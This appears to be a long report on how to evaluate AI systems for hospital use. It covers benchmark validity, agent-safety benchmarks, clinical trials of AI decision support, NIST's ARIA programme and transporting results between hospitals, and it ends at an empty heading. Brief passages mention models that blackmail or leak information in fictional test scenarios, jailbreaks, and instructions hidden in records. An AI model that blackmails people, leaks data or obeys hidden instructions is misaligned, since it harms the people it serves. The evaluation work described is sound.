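Even a careful scorer can miss a danger without information about who will receive the answer. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for advice about health and money. They wrote questions based on Reddit posts, worded so that anyone could have asked them, and gave them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

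Separately, people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 characteristics. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as chronic illness, heavy debt and having nobody to help them.

Another language model, OpenAI's o3, graded the safety of every answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client whose profile it was given. Both grades took into account how likely and severe the harm might be, and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards.

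Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When the grader had the profile, the same answers scored 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability. For clients with medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell to about 4, while the score for financial advice stayed about the same. For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", in both subjects and for all three models.

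The models in the first experiment had no chance to adapt their answers to the client because they were told nothing about them. Real users often mention something about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added one, three or five facts about the client to the question and collected new answers. They chose the facts in two ways, by asking regular users of language models what they would be likely to mention and by asking the professionals what mattered most for safe advice.

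The extra facts helped highly vulnerable clients most, raising their score from 3 to almost 4. But that was still about one point below the score from a grader without the profile. How the facts were chosen made no significant difference, largely because the two lists overlapped. For health questions, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts.

The main weakness is that the researchers didn't check o3's grades against those of human experts. They take some reassurance from finding the same pattern for every model and both subjects, but o3 did all the grading. If o3 tends to give lower grades whenever it reads about someone's hardships, whether or not the advice is dangerous for that person, the same pattern would appear everywhere. The two-point gap is therefore a rough figure.

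The direction is easier to believe. Advice to rest and see how you feel in the morning may be fine for a healthy adult who lives with family, but dangerous for someone who lives alone and takes blood thinners. The study also suggests a practical change to how the hospital tests Use B. The app can't see a patient's record, but the people grading its answers should, because the patient's condition affects the outcome whether or not the app knows about it. (Testing with real patients would also show what they actually mention.)

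### Safety scores and general ability

Another question about construct validity is whether safety benchmarks measure something different from general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

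Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and ACT, have a correlation of about 0.82. But more capable models did worse on sycophancy (−0.67) and somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training.

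Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. Their finding is a good reason to doubt a developer who cites a higher TruthfulQA score as evidence of special safety work. It matters less to a hospital, which only needs to know whether the system will do the job safely. In Use B, knowing that a sudden, severe headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain is part of both capability and safety.

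The 2024 figures describe models that are now old, and later work gives a more mixed picture. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's lives, scores 15 recent models separately on capability and harm avoidance. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points but lowered the harm-avoidance score by 0.09. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised capability by 0.61 and harm avoidance by 0.11. A buyer who paid for the more capable model in either pair would have gained almost no extra safety on this benchmark.

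*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a benchmark measures safety or capability can depend on how testers summarise its results. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The share of correct labels, averaged over the safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge, but the share of safe records labelled safe correlated at only 0.16.

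The measured correlation between knowledge and safety also depends on which models are tested. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). Among 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but it is unclear from the data whether the relationship really changed.

Wang and colleagues also found that one safety benchmark for agents can't replace another. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B got the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but on R-Judge it was the worst at recognising safe behaviour as safe. It may have scored well on AgentHarm because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which favours weak models.

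R-Judge's headline score has a different flaw. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored less than that, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

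Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in an earlier comparison, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some disagreement is expected because resisting hidden instructions in a web page and refusing a harmful task are different skills. Tests of the same behaviour can agree well. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. This is reasonable evidence that both tests measure harmful compliance, at least for the 19 models that could complete the agent tasks, but it isn't evidence that either measures safety in general.

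### What benchmarks are good for

General benchmarks still have advantages. Many people can share the cost of writing one, and a developer can run it overnight with an automated grader. Because everyone can use the same items, a hospital can compare a dozen models before paying to test any of them. These comparisons work best when the differences between models are large and persist when the scorer changes.

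Repeating the same test is also a good way to catch updates that make a model worse, called regressions. Suppose a model fails 30 of 1,000 items before an update and 45 afterwards. If these were two separate samples of 1,000, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. But because the items are the same, the tester can check which results changed. If 20 items went from pass to fail and only 5 went from fail to pass, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000. The tester should also run the old version twice to see how many results change without an update.

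A bad score can rule out a system with far fewer cases than approving one requires. Suppose a public benchmark contains 200 textbook emergencies, and a model tells 10 of those patients to stay at home. Its miss rate on such cases is almost certainly above 2%, while the limit for Use B is 0.1%. The hospital can reject that model without collecting 2,995 emergencies of its own. If the model had missed none, the hospital could conclude only that the model's miss rate on textbook cases is probably below 1.5%.

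A bad score rules a system out only if the failures are relevant to the use, the grader is right about them, and nothing else in the system would catch them. For Use A, where hospital doctors have the model summarise records, a poor score for resisting jailbreaks may not matter much. Malicious instructions hidden in a record would need a separate test.

A benchmark full of hostile prompts can produce a higher failure rate than ordinary users would see. Its failures show that a weakness exists, but not how often it will cause harm. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use, which is too strong as a general rule.

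### Claims a score can and can't support

The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another:

| Claim | Support from a benchmark score |
|---|---|
| This version of the model passed 97% of these prompts, according to this scorer | Direct |
| The update made the model worse on these prompts | Good, if the settings and scorer stayed the same and the change is larger than chance would explain |
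| Model X is less likely than model Y to help with fraud | Moderate, and stronger if several benchmarks and scorers agree |
| This model isn't good enough for Use B | Good, if it fails cases that the app will meet and no other part of the system catches them |
| The app will fail in 3% of real conversations | Poor, unless the prompts, users and configuration match those in real use |
| The app is safe enough for Use B | None by itself, because the score doesn't cover the nurse, the filter, the patients or the consequences of a mistake |

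A buyer needs more than the safety score to judge which row applies. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend that anyone who publishes a safety score also publish the grading model and its version, the grading instructions, the threshold for "unsafe" and the method of combining results. For Use B, the hospital should also ask for the individual prompts and responses. A doctor could read a hundred of them in a morning and check whether any of the prompts resemble what patients write and whether the scorer passed any responses the doctor would have failed.

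## Testing a system under its conditions of use

To learn how the symptom app (Use B) or the discharge-summary tool (Use A) will perform, the hospital has to test the finished system on inputs like those it will receive, and eventually with people using it.

The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices uses the term "clinical confirmation" for testing a device under its conditions of use, and places this step after benchmarking. Innolitics lists the paper's five methods in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure: tests on past patient data, shadow deployment, conversations with actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and prospective studies, which follow new cases as they arise. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA may not require a prospective study for every device.

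These are the main kinds of test, roughly in order of closeness to real use:

| Test | What goes in | Main cost | Closest FDA method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | Cases written from the description of use | Experts' time to write cases and agree on answers | Benchmarking |
| Simulated users | Conversations with an actor or a language model playing the user | Actors' fees, or checking that the simulation is realistic | Conversations with actors |
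| Past inputs | Old records or messages | Access to the data, and experts to grade the outputs | Tests on past patient data |
| Shadow deployment | Live inputs, with the outputs hidden | Connecting to live systems and waiting for enough cases | Shadow deployment |
| Supervised pilot | Live inputs, with real users and extra checks | Training, supervision and slower work | Prospective study, if planned as one |
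| Randomized trial | Live inputs or set tasks, with and without the system | Many participants over months | Prospective study |

Clinicians' judgements of real cases have no row because they are a way of grading, which testers can combine with several of these settings.

### Written scenarios

Testers write test cases for each kind of input in the description of use and agree on the right answers in advance. The FDA's paper, as Innolitics summarises it, suggests several for an app like Use B: an emergency that becomes clear only as the conversation develops, a patient whom the app might reassure too much, and the same symptom described in different dialects. A few doctors could write a useful set in days. The set can also include emergencies so rare that the hospital might not see one for years.

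Ramaswamy and colleagues independently tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for the public. They presented 60 cases written by clinicians under 16 conditions each, for a total of 960 responses. Three doctors independently rated the urgency of each case on a four-level scale. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the product rated 52% of emergencies too low and 65% of non-urgent cases too high, but did well on the two middle levels.

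Part of that pattern comes from the scale, because an emergency can only be misrated too low and a non-urgent case only too high. A good system would still rarely make either mistake. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the product handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours.

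Like a bad benchmark score, the 52% result is good evidence against using that version for a job like Use B. It can't be used to estimate how often real users get dangerous advice, because the researchers chose the cases and no patients took part.

### Simulated patients

In a simulated conversation, an actor or a second language model plays the patient and reveals some facts only when asked. This tests whether the app asks the right follow-up questions, which a written case that gives all the facts upfront can't test.

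A language model can simulate thousands of patients overnight, but the simulation may not be realistic. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA is asking how developers should account for the differences between synthetic and real data. A simulated patient will probably write in full sentences and answer every question, which many real patients won't do. Before relying on the simulation, the hospital could compare the simulated messages with a few hundred real ones for length, spelling and missing facts. Actors are likely to be more convincing, but they cost more per conversation and know from their script which symptom matters.

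### Past records, and what a reviewer can't see

Past inputs suit Use A because the hospital already has the records of patients who have gone home. These records contain the abbreviations, contradictions and gaps that test writers tend to leave out, and testing on them puts no patient at risk.

Medical Device Network reports that developers have tested many AI devices on the US market mainly in this way or with fixed benchmarks. In the FDA's view, such tests give a baseline but aren't designed to predict how a device behaves in live use. One reason is that a reviewer who sees only the written record can't judge what the record leaves out.

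*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have less training than doctors, examined each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later graded both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Three academic doctors also graded some of the cases, using only the written notes.

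The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments, and nearly all of them found the comments helpful. The academic doctors preferred the revised plans, but in a sample of 491 visits, the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that with the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They didn't detect significantly more illness.

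A plan can therefore look better on paper without being better for the patient. If a health worker never asked about a symptom, neither the model nor the academic doctors had that information. Missing information was only part of the problem, though. Giving the model the symptoms that the clinic's doctor had noted closed only a small fraction of the gap. The health workers would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor, so the model might help more with the routine cases they usually treat.

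For Use A, at least some of the graders should therefore be doctors who treated the patients. A doctor who remembers that a patient stopped taking a medicine on the ward can spot an error that graders could not find from the record alone.

### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the system runs on live inputs while its outputs affect nobody. For Use A, the tool would draft a summary for every patient leaving hospital, but doctors would keep writing their own letters without seeing the drafts. The hospital could then compare the drafts with the letters.

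Past records can be more complete than live ones, which may still lack a test result when the tool starts its draft. Shadow deployment would reveal such gaps, along with slow responses and failed connections. It also tests the tool on the current mix of patients instead of last year's. The hospital should decide beforehand what to do if a hidden draft contains a warning that the doctor missed, because someone reading the drafts may notice it while there is still time to act.

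Use B is much harder to test this way, because each patient's message depends partly on what the app has just asked. The hospital could run the model silently on chats with human nurses, but the nurses would be asking the questions, so the test would cover the final advice and miss the app's questioning. For this app, testing with actors may be closer to real use than a shadow deployment. That fits the FDA's ranking, though the ranking would be wrong for Use A.

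Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used the method for another purpose. Its tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and checks what clinicians enter in a patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest.

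The silent half, in which clinicians did not see the warnings, provided a baseline for how often a visit would end with a red warning unresolved. In the first month, clinicians who saw the warnings left only slightly fewer unresolved. Penda reviewed the warnings, found them generally sound, and concluded that clinicians were often ignoring good advice. A shadow deployment for everyone would have confirmed the quality of the warnings, but it would not have revealed that they had little effect on the clinicians who saw them.

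### Testing the person and the system together

Scenarios, past records and shadow deployment all measure the system's output. Whether patients are helped or harmed depends on what somebody does with that output, so evaluators should often test the person and the system together. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA is considering the human-AI team as the unit of analysis for some devices.

A 2026 study by Bean et al. shows why a system should be tested under its conditions of use. As *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* summarises it, 1,298 members of the public worked on ten medical scenarios, either with a language model or in a control group. The three models used in the study did well on the scenarios on their own. But people who used them were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care, and were worse at identifying the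 relevant conditions. People and models exchanged incomplete information, and people had trouble using the models' suggestions.

The cases were invented, and someone in real pain may describe it more fully than a volunteer reading from a card. But medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The same summary describes a 2024 trial by Goh et al. in which access to a model didn't significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone.

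Use B shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80% of patients with an emergency mention the crucial symptom, the app gives those patients the right advice 98% of the time, and 90% of those who get the right advice follow it. If everyone else stays at home, about 71% get to hospital. Raising the app's accuracy from 98% to 100% would increase that to only 72%, while better questions that led 90% of patients to mention the symptom would increase it to 79%.

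A person can also improve on the model's output, but only if they can tell good advice from bad. In the Nigerian study, health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. So the test of Use A should grade the letters that doctors sign as well as the drafts, and the test of Use B should record where people say they would go after reading the advice.

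### A supervised pilot at Penda Health

In a supervised pilot, a limited number of real users act on the system's outputs, with extra checks. Penda introduced AI Consult this way. An early version in 2024 gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. This reasonably supported a larger pilot, though 99 clean cases show only that the rate of harmful advice is probably below 3%.

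In January 2025, Penda began giving half of its clinicians a new version of the tool that ran automatically, and it found two problems that testing the model alone would not have revealed. For the first month, staff watched clinicians at every clinic use the tool. They found that it slowed down as more clinicians used it at once, so its advice often came too late. Earlier testing had missed this, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also found that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so it coached them to write during the visit.

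Korom and colleagues then compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians got AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

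This is a favourable result from ordinary clinics, and random assignment makes it stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. However, OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis. More importantly, the graders saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, as in Nigeria. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

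### The randomized trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomized 103 clinicians at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. These raw figures are slightly misleading because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that AI Consult prevented about 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

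The notes improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a grader would consider the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. Perhaps care did improve, but most patients with minor illnesses would have recovered within two weeks anyway. Or perhaps better notes had little effect on care. The trial can't show which explanation is right, but it makes a large short-term benefit unlikely. In the earlier study, Penda had also coached clinicians to act on the warnings and told them how they ranked against colleagues, whereas the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

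Many good warnings still had no effect. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and rated about 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 19.5% of them fully and another 57.3% in part. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

The trial found no sign that the tool caused harm, but Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of safety. The trial recorded only 33 hospitalizations and deaths. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events could require more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. Even a randomized trial can therefore miss the failures that matter most in Use B, so the hospital would still need scenarios and enriched samples to look for them.

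### A trial of possible misuse

Researchers can also run a randomized trial to test whether AI helps people do something dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model the process of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. They worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.

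Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the three core tasks, and the difference was not significant. Benchmarks had suggested a larger effect, because leading models were outperforming experts on written biology questions. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video conveys manual technique better than text.

The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Only nine people across both groups finished, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further through most of the individual steps. The researchers later pooled the evidence and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. For a safety decision,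 the upper end of that range matters more than the lack of a significant difference.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a very different result for computer-based tasks, where access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Both results can be right, because a correct answer on a screen completes the task in this study but is only a step towards completing it in the other.

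The laboratory trial also tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The trial is therefore better evidence of a gap between benchmarks and physical work at that time than of what a novice could do with AI now.

### NIST's three levels of testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine several kinds of test in one programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they normally would.

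*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that covered seven applications from five organisations. Testers used harmless tasks to represent more serious ones. For example, discussing a television series without revealing the plot stood in for handling private information. The other two tasks were planning meals around dietary restrictions and planning trips without inventing facts.

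In the same report, NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel planner and television guide looked safer with fixed prompts than with ordinary users, while the meal planner looked much less safe. A model test can therefore overstate or understate how safe an application is in ordinary use. The television guide scored worse in ordinary use than under deliberate attack, mainly because users rated the quality of its information poorly. Each application's overall score is the worst of its three results, which is a cautious way to combine them.

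The figures illustrate a method but are weak evidence about the applications. The meal planner's fixed prompts were eight questions about the same holiday barbecue, so its figure of 6.30 could easily change with a different set. Grading was also difficult, even for these simple tasks. In 111 of 741 initial judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, the annotator couldn't tell.

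NIST has since moved towards helping others run such tests. It lists a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, dated September 2026. It also took comments until October on TEVV-Athlon, a draft method for designing tests around a system's own risks and objectives. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026) describes the method as having four stages.

### Are the results out of date when they arrive?

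The strongest practical objection to trials is that AI changes faster than researchers can finish them. The Penda trial ended in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. By then, developers had released much better models than GPT-4o. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers with a commercial interest in cheaper approval, calls a study before release a "snapshot" of one model version and one test population. It would put more of the effort into monitoring after release. The FDA is asking whether it should sometimes accept less study before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward. For Use B, though, monitoring would find some dangerous errors only after a patient had acted on them.

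Some tests can be done quickly. ChatGPT Health launched in January, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, and the evaluation of it came out on 23 February 2026. A hospital that has built a set of scenarios or a shadow deployment can reuse it to test new versions.

A hospital could also run one slow trial to find out whether a quick measure predicts patient outcomes and, if it does, repeat only the quick measure for each update. Drug regulators use surrogate endpoints this way. Finding such a measure is difficult. In the Penda trial, the quality of clinical notes, an obvious candidate, improved without a clear benefit to patients.

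Findings about people may stay valid longer than findings about models. A new model won't stop clinicians from writing their notes after the patient has left. But better models could overcome some human problems, for example by asking patients for the facts they leave out, so the hospital can't assume that an old result about people still holds.

How quickly a result goes out of date also depends on what it is supposed to show. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to reason better. If an older model already helped patients, a newer one in the same role will probably help too, provided the hospital checks that the update hasn't broken anything. But a reassuring result about misuse becomes less reliable as models improve. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against using their trial to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

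## What carries over from one context to another

Testing can take months and thousands of cases, so few developers can repeat it for every hospital, language and group of patients. Suppose a second hospital wants the symptom app (Use B), which the first hospital has tested on its own patients. Whether the second hospital can rely on those results depends on how the two hospitals differ. Statisticians call applying results from one setting to another "transport", and they have a theory of when it is valid.

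### Reweighting for a different mix of patients

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, start with a randomized trial in Los Angeles. Researchers want to apply its results to New York City, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect in both cities on people of the same age, the researchers can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and average those effects using New York's ages:

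P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), added up over every group z

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The term "do(x)" means that researchers gave people the treatment instead of observing who happened to take it. The asterisk marks the new city, so P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in each age group.

For Use B, x is giving patients the app and y is wrong advice. Suppose the app gives wrong advice to 1% of patients under 75 and 6% of older patients. At the first hospital, 90% of users are under 75, so the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. At the second, 40% are under 75, so the rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4%. The error rate within each age group is the same at both hospitals, but the overall rate is more than twice as high at the second.

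The second hospital can work this out without testing the app again by counting its patients in each age group. But it also needs the app's error rate for each group, so it can't calculate the result if the developer published only the 1.5% average.

The new estimate is also less precise than the original. Suppose the first hospital tested 1,000 conversations, including 100 with older patients, and found six errors among those 100. At 95% confidence, the true error rate for older patients could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. That uncertainty has little effect on the overall error rate at the first hospital, where older patients are a tenth of users. At the second, the overall rate could be from about 2% to 8%, even if the 1% for younger patients is exactly right.

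### When the same type of case behaves differently

Reweighting fails if patients of the same type get different results at the two hospitals. For example, many of the second hospital's older patients might ask a relative to type for them, and the relative might leave out half the symptoms. The error rate for older patients there could then be 12% instead of 6%. Changing the weights can't correct this, because the 6% rate is wrong for the second hospital's older patients.

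Sorting patients into the wrong groups causes the same problem. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Language skill doesn't affect how the treatment works, but it tends to vary with age, which does. Suppose the first hospital had sorted its results by message length. There, 80% of short messages come from younger patients in a hurry, so the error rate for short messages is 2%. At the second hospital, 80% of short messages come from older patients who find typing hard, so the rate is 5%, even though the app's error rate at each age is the same at both hospitals.

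The topic of a question can also be a poor way to group cases. Kempermann and colleagues found that the same answer to the same health question can be safe for one person and somewhat unsafe for another.

If New Yorkers' language skills differ because New Yorkers are older, the researchers may have to adjust the Los Angeles result. They should use it unchanged if people in both cities are equally old and New Yorkers learn the language younger. When nobody has recorded ages, both explanations fit the same data, so the researchers can't tell from the data alone which is right. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over depends on what causes what, and not only on statistics.

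A selection diagram records what is known about how two settings, such as two hospitals, might differ. It has arrows from causes to effects, plus a marker on every part of the process that might differ between the settings. Leaving a part unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) addresses how to decide, for any such diagram, whether the two settings have enough in common for an experimental result to carry over. If every part has a marker, nothing carries over, and the second hospital has to run its own study.

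The mix of cases can also depend on the system, because the app's questions shape what patients type next. The second hospital therefore can't use transcripts from its telephone line to predict the mix of later messages.

Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires enough background knowledge to judge where two populations may differ. We may not know enough about a language model to draw its diagram, since even a small change of phrasing might matter. But a hospital that reuses old results makes assumptions about these differences whether or not it writes them down. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private," and drawing a diagram at least lets other people see the assumptions.

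### When emergencies are rarer

As with an enriched test sample, the share of the app's alerts that are real depends on how common emergencies are. Suppose an early version catches 90% of emergencies (its sensitivity) and correctly reassures 95% of other patients (its specificity). The hospital first offers it to patients who have just had surgery, and 10% of those who write have an emergency. For every 1,000 patients who write, the app gives 90 correct alerts and 45 false ones, so 67% of its alerts are real.

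The hospital then opens the app to the general public, where only 1% of users have an emergency. Now 1,000 users produce 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so only 15% of alerts are correct. But advice to stay at home becomes more reliable, since it is wrong for about 0.1% of the members of the public who receive it, compared with 1.2% of the surgical patients who do.

The second hospital can calculate all this in advance if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. Emergencies after surgery might be easier to recognise than those among the public. Staff may also respond differently. Emergency staff will probably take the alerts seriously when two out of three are real. If most are false, they may respond more slowly to all of them, including the real ones. Reweighting then no longer works, because the different mix of cases has changed how people treat the same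 type of case.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, shows how far performance can fall. It scored hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

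*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

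The 12% partly reflects how few patients have sepsis, about 7% in this study. That doesn't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on how common the condition is. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it, but choosing a better threshold would have changed the number of alerts, not the AUC. Something else must have differed, such as the patients, the records or the definition of sepsis.

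In later work, also at Michigan, Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured how well the model's early predictions ranked patients. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model may therefore have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. If so, its score depends on when a hospital's doctors order tests, which differs between hospitals even for identical patients.

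In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. This advice implies that the original results did not carry over well enough. Local training also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so each hospital needs to test its own version.

### How medicine reuses evidence

Drug companies have long had to decide which trials to repeat in a new country. ICH, the international body behind M15, addressed this in its 1998 guideline E5, *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data*. Under E5, a company first considers whether its drug is likely to be sensitive to differences between populations, including differences in people's bodies, such as genes and weight, and in their surroundings, such as diet and medical practice. A drug is less likely to be sensitive if its safe range of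 doses is wide and the body can break it down in several ways.

If doubts remain, the company can run a bridging study, a smaller trial in the new region that tests whether the original results apply there. The study might measure how patients respond to several doses. If they respond as patients in the original trials did, the company can rely on those trials for the rest of its evidence.

The second hospital could do the same with Use B, for example by testing the app on 200 conversations with its own older patients. If the 6% error rate carries over, the hospital should find about 12 errors. If it finds 25, the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and the hospital shouldn't rely on the original results.

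A match would be less reassuring about rare failures. Two hundred cases can't confirm that the app misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, so the hospital would be assuming that an app with the usual rate of common errors also has the usual rate of rare ones. In medicine, rare harms can be concentrated in one group. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which was discovered through reports of side effects. The discovery led to a warning and adjusted doses for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

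ICH's guideline E11A, *Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024), covers the similar problem of using evidence from adults to support a drug for children. Under the guideline, companies assess how similar the two groups are in their disease, in how the drug acts in the body and in how they respond to treatment. The more similar the groups are, and the stronger the evidence for that, the less new data a company has to collect.

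For example, the FDA accepts evidence from adults that a drug prevents partial-onset seizures, which start in one part of the brain, as evidence that it works in children aged two and over. The drug's maker still has to find the dose that gives children blood levels similar to those in adults, and to collect safety data. The same reasoning would have been unsafe for depression, because several antidepressants that work in adults did no better than placebo in trials with children.

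This approach works for seizures because researchers have good reason to think that the same amount of drug in the blood has the same effect at both ages. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for a language model. Two hospitals can confirm that they run the same version of a model with the same instructions, but they can't conclude from this that it will respond the same way to their different patients.

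### Languages and graders

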